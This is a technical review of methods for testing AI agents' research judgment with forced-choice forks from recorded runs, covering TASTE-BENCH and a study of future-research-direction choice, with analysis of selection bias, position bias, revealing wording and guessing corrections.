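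Some of the labels may be better than this suggests. If an agent makes the same mistake almost every time, its probability of success is already low before the mistake and barely falls afterwards. Restarting it at that step won't help either, since it will probably make the mistake again. Restarts with the same agent therefore can't show whether a label is wrong or correctly marks a habitual mistake, but forcing the agent to take a different direction at the marked step could.

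### How the choice of forks changes the result

The rule an evaluator uses to find forks affects what the test measures. The most tempting rule, keeping only the steps where different actions led to different outcomes, produces a sample that greatly exaggerates how much choices matter. The rule does make sense for repairing or training an agent. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for steps in failed runs where another action turns failure into success, and *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar criterion to explain and repair failures.

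Suppose there are 1,000 steps with two possible directions each. At 50 of them, one direction succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. At the remaining 950, both succeed half the time, so the choice makes no difference. The evaluator runs each direction once and keeps the steps where one run succeeded and the other failed. On average, this keeps 34 of the 50 real decisions and 475 of the other steps. The choice appears to determine the outcome at all 509, but it has no effect at 93% of them, and the true success rates of the two directions differ by an average of 4 percentage points. A mined fork has the same problem if the evaluator kept it because its recorded results differed.

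New rollouts on the 509 forks would correct the size of the gap if the evaluator discards the runs used to select those forks. They wouldn't correct the distortion from using only failed runs. If the evaluator keeps only forks where an alternative rescued a failure, the agent's original choice always looks wrong, so a test-taker could get a perfect score by rejecting it every time.

The study by Li, Duan and colleagues has the opposite problem because it included successful runs. A message at a random step lowered the average score, by up to 0.32 for one agent on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this harm is real, but a run with full marks can't improve, and some successful runs were lucky. When continued again from that step, the lucky runs would score lower on average even if the message had no effect. It would be fairer to compare the results with new continuations from the same state without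 a message.

Choosing forks by uncertainty has a different drawback, because it leaves out confident mistakes. Suppose the bug-report agent would choose the larger model 98% of the time. The entropy of that choice is close to zero, so a selector based on uncertainty skips the step, even though the agent loses three points there almost every time. The steps it selects will probably include many near-ties, since an agent has most reason to hesitate between options of similar value. The agent would then seem to make many wrong choices that each lose few points.

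This kind of selection can happen before anyone looks at individual steps. Bogdan and colleagues used ten mathematics problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They needed variation to measure anything, but the rule excludes problems that the model reliably gets wrong, where confident mistakes are common. The 5% threshold in the forking-token study similarly removes every alternative that the model was unlikely to choose.

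### Sampling steps at random

The simplest way to avoid these biases is to choose steps without looking at either the outcome or the agent's uncertainty. The evaluator can test every step, as Li, Duan and colleagues did. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does something similar for search agents, deleting each document shown at each search step in turn and rerunning the remaining steps. Testing every step is practical when a run takes minutes. For longer runs, the evaluator can draw a random sample. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates a model's success rate per step from a random subset of moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with a known correct move at every step. In research the correct step isn't known, so the evaluator has to branch the run at each sampled step.

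An evaluator of research agents could take a set of runs, including successes and failures, and draw stopping times at random from each part of the budget. Drawing by time rather than by step keeps long series of small debugging commands from dominating the sample. At each stop, the evaluator would resample the agent to collect directions it might take, then add directions from experts or other agents who have read only the run up to that point. The added directions are needed to find confident mistakes, because the agent itself will rarely propose the better alternative. Every direction would get the same number of new rollouts. Forks where the directions turn out equal would stay in the results, because they help measure how often a choice matters.

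Most random stops will land on routine work, and running branches there is wasteful. The evaluator can reduce the waste by using uncertainty or a log-reading model to flag promising steps and testing more of those, as long as some of the others also have a known chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 steps were eligible and a selector flagged 100 of them. The evaluator tests half the flagged steps and one in twenty of the rest, with these invented results:

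| | Eligible steps | Tested | Genuine decisions found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 3 | 60 |

Each tested step in the first row represents two steps, and each in the second row represents twenty. With these weights, an estimated 100 of the 1,000 steps were real decisions, including 60 that the selector missed. Without them, the estimate would be about a quarter of all steps, because 23 of the 95 tested steps were decisions. The estimate of 60 is very uncertain because it is based on only three cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 165. Narrowing that range would require running branches at many more steps that look unimportant.

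Stopping the run at random points also captures decisions to continue in the same direction. Many of these points will fall partway through a direction, for instance two hours into training the larger model, when the log shows no choice. The evaluator can still run one branch that continues training and another that switches to the labels, and find out whether the agent should have switched.

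## Decision questions built from recorded runs

Running every direction at a random sample of stops takes a lot of computing. Pan and colleagues avoided this by building TASTE-BENCH, a benchmark of 502 questions, from forks they found in existing records. Each question gives a model the task, the prefix and two directions, and the model has to pick the better direction.

The engineering records are 2,677 runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents on SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks in which an agent must change real software so that it passes hidden tests. The research records are 1,132 runs on 47 machine-learning research tasks, published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The research agents used older models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.

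### Parallel attempts and detours

A *parallel fork* comes from one passing and one failing attempt at the same task. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads both attempts in full and looks for a point where the agents handled the same subproblem differently. It then writes each agent's approach as a neutral next step of one to three sentences. Its instructions are to reject the pair if the results differed mainly because of a typo, a crash or luck, or if earlier differences between the attempts already made the better option identifiable. The passing attempt's approach becomes the right answer.

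A *detour fork* comes from a single run in which the agent went wrong and recovered. GPT-5.6 Sol must quote four passages, in order, showing that the agent committed to a direction, saw it fail, committed to another, and succeeded. A program checks the quotes, their order, and whether the failure passage contains a real sign of failure, such as an error message. The prefix ends just before the agent commits to the direction it later abandons, and the recovery becomes the right answer.

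Suppose the bug-report agent starts on the larger model, runs out of GPU memory after an hour, and corrects the labels instead. That run could supply a detour fork with "correct the labels" as the answer. If the agent had stayed with the larger model, its mistake could appear only in a parallel fork, which would require another attempt that corrected the labels and did better.

### From 4,657 candidates to 502 questions

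GPT-5.6 Sol found 4,657 candidate forks and, following its instructions, rejected all but 1,809. Pan and colleagues then applied two filters, using four other models as judges: Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

In the *trivial* filter, the judges saw only the two options, without the task or the prefix. If all four chose correctly, Pan and colleagues discarded the question as too easy to guess. This filter removed 1,080 questions, including one that offered a choice between a general program for solving coding problems and a program that returned stored answers to three problems and nothing for the rest.

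In the *undecidable* filter, the judges saw the full record, including how each direction continued and how the grader scored it. A question survived only if all four agreed with its label. One that did not survive came from a task about fooling an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. The labelled answer was an attack that changed one pixel and had worked 43% of the time. The alternative had worked 80% of the time with three pixels, and it lost only because it later ran out of time on the full set of images, although the task stated no time limit. This filter removed another 227 questions, leaving these:

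| | Engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel forks | 124 | 48 |
| Detour forks | 266 | 64 |
| Total | 390 | 112 |

Only 112 of the questions are about research, and 48 of those are parallel questions from just eight tasks. Answers to questions about the same task tend to be right or wrong together, so the research scores are less certain than they would be with 112 separate problems.

### A research question in full

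One of the parallel research forks comes from a task in which an agent must repair a damaged language model. Only the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token, is damaged. The damage has raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent can train on a supplied text collection and compare the table with that of a smaller, undamaged model.

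Before the fork, the agent has tried filling the table with random numbers, which made the loss worse. It has listed other ideas, including checking whether somebody shuffled the rows. It then compares the two tables, sees that the damaged one contains much smaller numbers, and concludes that the rows have probably been scaled down and not shuffled. The options are:

- Train the damaged table on the text and leave the rest of the model fixed.
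- Multiply the whole table by a range of constants and keep the best result.

Training is the right answer. In the recorded attempts, 200 training steps brought the loss down to 7.38, while the best constant only reached 10.15. The gap is so large that one run of each is probably enough. A test-taker could also have predicted this result, because training can adjust each number separately, while multiplying by a constant only repairs damage that is the same everywhere. The main trap is trusting the agent's diagnosis.

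That diagnosis was wrong. According to *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which uses the same task, the damage consists of 50,257 scrambled rows. The official solution's score corresponds to a loss of about 2.8, and none of 19 earlier agent runs found its approach. The most valuable decision at this point would have been to return to the shuffling idea, but neither option includes it, so an agent can't earn credit for it.

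### How the models scored

Pan and colleagues tested 14 models. Each model answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders to control for position bias, and had to be right both times. The headline score is the average of a model's engineering and research scores, so each research question counts about three and a half times as much as an engineering one. These are the three highest scores:

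| | Average | Engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 46.7% | 64.3% |

On the research questions, the three models are only two correct answers apart.

The paper gives 25% as the score for random guessing. This is correct for a model that guesses afresh each time, but a model that guesses once per question and keeps that guess in both orders would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same direction in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions and was right on 292 of those 448, or 65%. Its score of 59.7% is therefore less far above chance than the 25% baseline suggests.

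Some results are worse than guessing. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 94 of the 266 engineering detours. Its answer changed with the order on only 51 questions in the whole benchmark. Even if all 51 were engineering detours, it chose the wrong direction both times on at least 121 of the 266. Something about these questions makes the model more likely to pick the wrong option.

The way the forks are made may explain this. The wrong option in a detour is what the agent did next, presumably because it looked sensible, whereas a parallel fork takes its prefix from the passing attempt, so the agent's next step is the right option. A model that follows the agent's apparent plan will therefore tend to do well on parallel forks and badly on detours. The engineering averages fit this explanation (58.1% on parallel forks and 35.9% on detours), but the research averages are almost equal (50.9%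 and 50.8%).

### Later evidence and longer reasoning

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate how far into the future someone at the fork would need to see before the right answer became clear. Average accuracy across the 14 models fell steeply with this distance:

| What makes the answer clear | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact in the prefix | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints in the prefix | 219 | 42.9% |
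| The first result after the fork | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or more work | 69 | 21.0% |

The pattern is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 had the right answer when it assigned the ratings, though it seems to show that models struggle to predict later results. If GPT-5.5 could identify a decisive fact in the prefix, other models could probably find it too, so some of the fall comes from how the levels were defined. The last row may also include reasonable choices that failed for unpredictable reasons.

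The benchmark contains few choices with distant effects. GPT-5.5 put 377 of the 502 questions in the first two rows, where the prefix alone is enough, and judged that only 13 needed substantial later work. TASTE-BENCH is therefore a weak test of decisions whose effects take hours to appear, though these decisions are the main reason for testing research judgment this way.

More reasoning had little effect overall. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, accuracy changed by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval −3.2 to +2.8) and by +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a lower-scoring model (−1.6 to +6.0). But on the research questions, Luna's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, or 12 more correct answers. Sol showed no such gain, and Luna's might be due to chance, so it is still unclear whether more reasoning helps with research choices.

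Pan and colleagues argue that taste is partly separate from the ability to finish tasks, because scores on TASTE-BENCH and SWE-bench Verified have a correlation of only 0.63. But this estimate is based on 11 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.89. For the engineering questions alone, the correlation is 0.37, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.79. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also describes design flaws and contamination that stopped SWE-bench Verified from meaningfully measuring coding ability. Scores on the two benchmarks could therefore diverge even if judgment and coding ability were strongly correlated.

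### How reliable is the answer key?

Some labels in the parallel forks are probably wrong by chance, because each direction has only one recorded result and the pairs were chosen for their opposite results. Wrong labels lower the scores of models with good judgment and narrow the gap between them and weaker models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions are meant to exclude lucky results, but this requires a model to work out from a log why an attempt failed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, tested explanations of this kind. They had GPT-4o identify what went wrong in failed runs by teams of agents, change the instructions at that point, and rerun the team three times. Across 234 such tests on web-search and general-assistant tasks, the results were:

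- In 49 tests, at least two of the three reruns succeeded, which supports the explanation.
- In 46, the agents followed the new instructions but made little or no further progress, which counts against it.
- In 16, they made progress without solving the task reliably.
- In 123, there was no clear verdict, often because the agents failed to carry out the change.

They also found that several changes could each repair the same failure, so a run may not have a single decisive fork. The task was easier for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a much newer model and could compare a failed attempt with a successful one. But Pan and colleagues did not test its explanations by rerunning the forks.

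The two attempts in a parallel fork also have different histories. Both agents had reached the same subproblem, but the one that failed might have had less budget left or an undetected bug in its code. If that caused the failure, the label is wrong, and test-takers with good judgment will lose points. The test-taker also reads only the passing attempt's history, which may reveal the answer if that agent had already prepared for the direction it was about to take.

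Test-takers also see less than the agents did. The prompt shortens any command output over 700 characters and names edited files without showing the edits. A missing detail could make the right answer impossible to work out, which would lower scores.

Detours, which make up 330 of the 502 questions, have a more basic problem. The agent took the "wrong" direction, recovered and completed the task, so the only recorded rollout of that direction ended in success. The "right" direction has no rollout from the fork, because the agent only took it after learning from the failure. The record shows that the detour took some effort, but not that it led to a worse final result.

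One detour comes from a run in which the agent had to find the formula behind a table of numbers. It already knew the answer was roughly 1/X4 plus something involving X3. It tried linear terms in X3, saw that they didn't fit, and tried the other permitted functions until it found that the missing term was a cosine. The answer key treats the linear attempt as the wrong choice. But trying the simplest explanation first is often good research practice, and here it took little effort and didn't prevent the agent from finding the formula.

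The engineering labels also depend on SWE-bench Pro's hidden tests. OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the task description, and others are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The share of flawed tasks among TASTE-BENCH's questions could be higher or lower. Parallel forks require tasks that some attempts pass and others fail, and an arbitrary hidden requirement can produce that pattern.

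One published example is close to this. The agent must pass login settings from one part of a program to another, and it can either copy five named fields or hand over the whole block that contains them. Copying the fields is right because the hidden test rejects the two extra fields in the block. A careful reader of the task might work this out, but the question is mostly about what the test's author expected.

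### What the filters do to the scores

The trivial filter makes the benchmark harder. Before filtering, the four judges correctly answered 76% to 86% of the parallel engineering questions from the options alone. The wording probably gave some answers away. In other cases, the judges may have recognised a sound general principle, and knowing such principles is part of good judgment. The filter removes both kinds of question. The judges scored 35% to 64% on the questions that remained, so the benchmark contains fewer forks where the better-sounding direction is the right one.

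Filtering questions with a model can also change which model ranks first. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering language test sets with stronger models lowered every tested model's score and changed the ranking, particularly disadvantaging models that shared a base with the filtering model. The trivial filter is milder because it keeps a question if even one judge gets it wrong. But it removed 60% of the questions it was applied to, so the absolute scores depend heavily on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 59.7% on the remaining questions does not mean that it would choose badly at 40% of the forks in an ordinary run.

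The undecidable filter probably raises scores, since it removes doubtful labels and close calls. It is a weaker check than the judges' unanimous agreement suggests, because they could see which direction had passed. They didn't simply copy the grader's result, since the filter would then have kept the image-classifier question. But it is much easier to agree that one attempt did better than to establish that the choice at the fork was the reason.

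GPT-5.6 Sol's top ranking also calls for some caution because the same model wrote the questions. It had no memory of them during the test, but it may have described the options in ways that make them easier for it to judge, or selected forks whose logic it can follow. Testing the models on a second set written by another company's model would show whether this matters.

### Human agreement before and after the results

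Two people reviewed 100 questions, 70 from the benchmark and 30 that the filters had rejected. For each one, they first chose a direction as if they were at the fork, then read summaries of what happened and judged which decision had been better. They could also say that neither was meaningfully better or that the choice did not explain the difference in results.

Pan and colleagues report 98.8% agreement with the labels, but this figure covers only judgments made after the reviewers had seen the results, and it excludes 28 of the 200 judgments, in which the reviewers did not clearly favour either direction. Counting those 28 as failures to confirm the label gives 170 out of 200, or 85%. That may understate agreement on the benchmark, because many of the 28 could concern the rejected questions.

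The reviewers' first choices would be more informative, but Pan and colleagues do not report how many were right. A score of 59.7% is poor if people choose correctly 90% of the time before seeing the results. If people are right only 60% of the time, the best models already match them, and many of the remaining answers may be impossible to predict.

Another benchmark with a similar name, *TASTE*, does provide a human comparison. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research and tested whether models shared their preferences. On 92 pairs, they estimated human agreement at 77%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 60%. Their answer key doesn't depend on the luck of a single run, but nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' shared preference could be wrong. *Agent-Editing World Model* also bases a test on opinion. Its answer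 key consists of model-written labels for 3,000 individual agent actions, so it includes any mistakes the labelling models share.

### Training a model on the forks

If the answer key contains information about good decisions, a model should be able to learn from it. Pan and colleagues tested this with the engineering questions and Qwen3.6-27B. One copy of the model, the teacher, received each question with the right answer and wrote reasoning that led to it. They trained a second copy, the student, to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the answer. They split the questions into two halves with no tasks in common, trained a student on each half, and tested it on the other.

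The share of questions the student answered correctly in both orders rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, slightly above Claude Opus 5's engineering score. Some of this gain could come from answering more consistently. Pan and colleagues also combined each model's probabilities from the two orders into a single choice. The student then got 287 of 390 questions right, compared with 207 for the untrained model. The questions came from tasks the student had never seen.

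The gain doesn't necessarily mean that the student judges software better. Two-thirds of these questions are detours, where the right answer is always to reject what the agent does next. A student that learned to recognise the agent's plan and always choose the other option could get up to 68% right without understanding which approach works. Separate results for detours and parallel forks would help show how much of the gain comes from this strategy.

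The advice experiment is a better test, because it measures whether the choices help an agent finish its work. Pan and colleagues took 41 tasks that the student had not trained on, with 98 forks between them. For each fork, they wrote a note that described the situation, one direction to avoid and one to take. An untrained Qwen3.6-27B agent received all the notes for a task before it started. The results were:

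| Notes given to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| The student's choices | 33.7% |
| The answer key's choices | 39.0% |

The answer key's choices raised the number of solved tasks from 6 to 16 out of 41, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.004). The student agreed with the key at 77 of the 98 forks and achieved most of the same gain. Its solve rate of 33.7% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it is presumably an average over several runs, but the paper does not state how many.

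But besides recommending a direction, the notes showed the agent in advance where earlier attempts at the same task had diverged, which is useful even when the recommendation is wrong. They also included instructions to run tests, read the output and fix any failures before submitting, which the agent without notes apparently did not receive. Where a hidden test checks for a requirement missing from the task description, a note could simply reveal that requirement.

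Pan and colleagues did not run a control with random or deliberately wrong advice. With random advice, the agent would get the same notes and the same instruction to run tests, except that a coin flip would decide which direction each note recommends. If the agent still solved about a third of the tasks, the student's judgment would have contributed little. If its success fell back towards 14.6%, most of the gain would have come from choosing the right direction.

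## How the options, their order and their wording affect the answer

At hour six of the bug-report project, a forced-choice probe might read: "Which direction should the project take next? A. Correct the labels. B. Train a larger model." An agent that picks A may have weighed the two directions well. It may also have picked A because A came first, or because the evaluator made it sound better. An *artifact* is a feature of the question that changes the answer although the agent's judgment stays the same. Four artifacts matter for these probes, and each needs its own test:

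| Artifact | What could happen in the bug-report probe | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The agent picks the labels because they come first | Swap the options, and also repeat the original order to measure ordinary variation |
| Revealing wording | One option reads "fix the wrong labels that are limiting accuracy" | Show the options to a model without the task or the prefix |
| Framing | The question asks what is wrong with the data | Change the question and leave the options alone |
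| Choice of alternatives | The labels look good beside "submit the current model now" | Replace one option, or remove the best one, and ask again |

### Choosing what a paper should do next

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose between research directions, presenting the options in both orders and under several framings. They started from 41 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. Each question gave a paper's goal, hypotheses and main results, and the model chose which of two directions the project should pursue next. One direction was the paper's own recommendation for future work. The other, the *distractor*, was a recommendation from a similar paper.

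Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted this material and rewrote every recommendation as a single sentence in a standard style. Each distractor had to be within 25% of the length of the authors' direction, and Sonnet had to judge it plausible as a next step and different from everything the authors had recommended. After a manual review, 80 pairs from 19 papers remained. In one pair, about a project that trains agents to search biomedical papers, neither option is obviously wrong. The authors wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as following citations, while the distractor would let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

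Eight models answered each pair once in each order, at temperature zero:

| Model | Authors' direction both times | Distractor both times | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
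| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

A model that made a new random guess each time would score 25%, 25% and 50%. With only 80 pairs, the figures in the first column are uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the ranking is approximate. The models are older than the leaders on TASTE-BENCH.

The first column measures what Trehan and Chopra call "author alignment", not accuracy, because nobody carried out either direction. They acknowledge that some distractors could be better than the recommended direction. Authors may recommend what suits their own laboratory, or leave their best idea out of the paper because they are already working on it. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the distractor in both orders, and on three pairs all eight did. The models may share a bias, or those distractors may have been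 good ideas.

A simple rule beats all eight models on this measure. It picks the direction whose numerical representation is more similar to that of the project description. The rule would choose the authors' direction in 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), regardless of their order. A future model that reached 80% might therefore have learned only to match topics. The tested models don't seem to have relied much on similarity. They chose the distractor both times in 25% of cases where the authors' direction was more similar to the project, and in 30% of cases where the distractor was more similar.

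In a small pilot, ten people gave 108 responses on 23 of the pairs. Most had a bachelor's degree, and their median experience in machine learning was three years. They declined to choose 13 times and picked the authors' direction in 58 of the other 95 responses, or 61%. On three pairs, everyone who chose picked the distractor, but that was only two to five people per pair.

Each person saw a given pair in only one order, so the human results should be compared with each model's average over single orders, not with the table's first column. That average is the first column plus half of the third, and it ranges from 55% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is still rough because the models answered all 80 pairs, while the people answered a filtered subset. The pilot does show that people also disagree about these choices.

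### Order effects and ordinary variation

Some of the changes in the last column may not be due to order. Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, and Trehan and Chopra asked each question only once per order. In an earlier version with three options and three samples per question, models were consistent at temperature zero on 45.7% to 91.4% of questions.

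Repeating a comparison in the same order helps separate the effect of order from random variation. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this with a model that compares pairs of items for political science studies. When the researchers resent 493 requests unchanged, the winner changed in 1.4% of cases. Swapping the items changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so order caused most of those changes. The model favoured the item listed second in the first study but had almost no preference for either position in the other. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from every later test.

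When a question has a clear answer, the order of the options matters little for strong models. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that reordering the options changed Gemma 4 31B's answer on 0% to 2.4% of items in three simple classification tasks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested academic exam questions with the correct answer in each of four positions. When models answered directly and without examples, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. The paper calls models that reason at length before answering "nearly immune" to position bias.

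Yet Qwen3 Max Thinking, which is such a model, changed its choice on 26.2% of the research pairs. The measures differ, since the gap in accuracy can be zero even when many answers change, as long as the changes cancel out. But models' research choices are probably also less stable. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. Two sensible research directions are often that close, so an answer that changes with the order may only mean that the two are nearly tied.

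Longer lists can make position bias worse. In the three-option pilot, Qwen3 Max Thinking chose the authors' direction 25.7% of the time when it came first and 68.6% when it came last. Claude Opus 4.5 chose it 42.9% and 71.4% of the time. Trehan and Chopra switched to pairs for this reason. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested far longer lists, of up to 160 candidates, and found that most models' choices were concentrated near the front instead. This persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models were responding to position, not to low numbers.

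### Correcting a score for guessing

Asking each question with the options in both orders makes it harder to score well by luck, but how much knowledge a score represents depends on how the model guesses. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and has no idea about the rest.

If it guesses independently in each order, it has a one-in-four chance of being right both times, so its expected score is

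k + (1 − k)/4.

If the agent always picks the same position when it doesn't know the answer, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so none of its guesses count and its score is k.

GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on TASTE-BENCH is 59.7%. The share of questions it answers correctly without guessing, k, depends on how it guesses on the rest. If it guesses independently in each order, k is (0.597 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 46%. If it always picks the same position, its guesses are never right in both orders, so k is 59.7%. If it makes one random guess per question and keeps it in both orders, guessing alone would score 50%, so k is (0.597 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 19%.

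The full counts show which kind of guessing is plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol got 292 of the 502 questions right in both orders, or 58.2% before the two domains are weighted equally. Each way of guessing predicts a different split of the other 210:

| | Right in both orders | Right in one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 292 | 54 | 156 |
| Independent guesses | 292 | 140 | 70 |
| Always the same position | 292 | 210 | 0 |
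| A random direction, kept in both orders | 292 | 0 | 210 |

Neither of the first two accounts fits, because the model was wrong in both orders far more often than they predict. Most of its mistakes therefore did not depend on order. If the 54 changed answers came from independent guessing, guessing also accounts for about 27 of the questions it got right in both orders and about 27 of those it got wrong in both. That leaves 265 questions on which it reliably chose the right direction and 129 on which it reliably chose the wrong one.

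The counts don't show what caused those 129. They may reflect arbitrary preferences, in which case a similar number of the 265 were right by luck. Or something in the questions, such as the agent's apparent plan in a detour fork, may have misled the model, in which case most of the 265 could reflect real knowledge. An evaluator should therefore publish all three counts instead of one corrected score.

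The research pairs show the same pattern. Across the eight models, Trehan and Chopra found 121 changed answers and 169 stable choices of the distractor. Independent guessing would produce twice as many changed answers as stable choices of the distractor, so much of the disagreement with the authors was consistent.

A model can choose the same option regardless of order and still choose badly. *TandemBench* (Li, Feng and Qin, 2026) tested whether models could pick the best of four plans for two cooks in a simulated kitchen. A model called CLM chose the same plan in all four orders on 92% of the questions, but its accuracy was 15.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

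### Wording that gives the answer away

An evaluator who knows how the branches turned out may describe the better one more precisely or more warmly without noticing. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues instructed their question writer, GPT-5.6 Sol, to give both options the same tone and level of detail, to avoid words such as "properly" and "mistakenly", and to leave out predicted results that would make one option the automatic choice. Their judge models still did so well from the options alone that a filter had to remove many of the questions.

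If a model scores high without seeing the context, that doesn't prove the wording is at fault. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options from three exam benchmarks without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The researchers also read 180 records of the models' reasoning. In some, the models relied on shallow cues, such as picking the only number that ended in 5. More often, they recalled relevant facts, rejected false options, or inferred the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time.

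In one example, the question asked which item demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction, and the options were a car engine (the correct answer), a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model, shown only the options, picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

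*BenchMarker* (2026) tests this distinction. Models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the original question, and another model checks whether the guess means the same as the original. An evaluator of research agents could instead ask for a guess about the state of the project. If a model infers from the options that many labels are wrong, the wording reveals a finding from the prefix. If it chooses to check the labels because checking data before buying more compute is usually wise, it has applied a sound general principle, and the wording may be fine.

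The evaluator can also write a plain and a detailed version of each direction and test all four pairings. An agent that keeps choosing whichever direction has the detailed version is responding to the style.

### The question around the options

Trehan and Chopra tested framing by returning to the 169 cases in which a model had chosen the distractor both times. They changed the prompt in four ways and asked again in both orders:

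| Change to the prompt | Distractor both times | Changed with the order | Authors' direction both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "AI research assistant" role | 73.4% | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| No research goal | 66.9% | 26.0% | 7.1% |
| "Which option is the better next move for this project?" | 80.5% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Predict what the paper's researchers would choose | 72.6% | 20.4% | 7.0% |

The last row covers 157 cases because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

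Complete reversals were rare, so the preferences mostly stayed the same under the new wording. The effect of the framing itself is less clear because the original prompt wasn't repeated for comparison, and some of the 169 choices would probably have changed even if it had been. The rerun also left out the pairs on which models had agreed with the authors, so it can't show whether a new framing would have led models to choose the distractor in some of those.

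Asking for a prediction of what the researchers would do had a larger effect on some models. GPT-5.2 Pro switched to the researchers' direction in 5 of 24 cases. Claude Opus 4.5 switched in 3 of 21, including one about a team of agents that chose the right member for a task 90% of the time. Opus first chose to make the team more reliable on long tasks, because at 90% accuracy, ten choices in a row would all be right only about 35% of the time. When asked for a prediction, it chose the researchers' plan to improve the software that coordinates the agents, reasoning that this would help with the system's weakest component.

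Both answers are reasonable because they respond to different questions. An evaluator who scores a forced-choice probe against branch values should therefore ask about the quantity the rollouts measure. In the bug-report project, the evaluator could ask which direction would give the higher expected test accuracy after the remaining fourteen hours. If the question were "Which would you pursue?", the agent could choose the more original idea and then be marked wrong for answering a different question.

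The TASTE-BENCH prompt tells models that exactly one direction is better. This produces a clear answer but rules out a tie, which is realistic at many forks. The reward-modelling survey cites a study in which models' answers to logically equivalent mathematics problems shifted towards the comparative word used in the problem, such as "more" or "less". The evaluator can check for this bias by asking one copy of the agent which direction would give the higher accuracy and another copy which would give the lower. A consistent agent will name different directions.

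### Recognising a good direction and thinking of one

Even a perfectly neutral list does part of the agent's work, because during a project the agent has to think of a direction before it can choose it. The chance that it takes a particular direction unprompted is

P(takes it) = P(thinks of it) × P(chooses it, having thought of it).

Of 20 copies of the bug-report agent, 6 started correcting labels. Suppose their reasoning shows that only 8 of the 20 considered doing so. The agent then considered correcting labels in 40% of its runs and chose it in 75% of those, which gives the overall rate of 30%. A forced-choice probe lists correcting labels as an option, so it measures only the second rate. If the agent chooses that option as often when the evaluator suggests it as when it has the idea itself, it will pass the probe 75% of the time but take the better direction in only 30% of its runs.

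If the two branches reach 81% and 78% accuracy, the choices made in the probe would average 80.25%, while the unprompted choices would average 78.9%. The 1.35-point difference comes from the idea supplied by the list. The evaluator can measure this effect by asking some copies of the agent an open question about what to do next and giving others the list.

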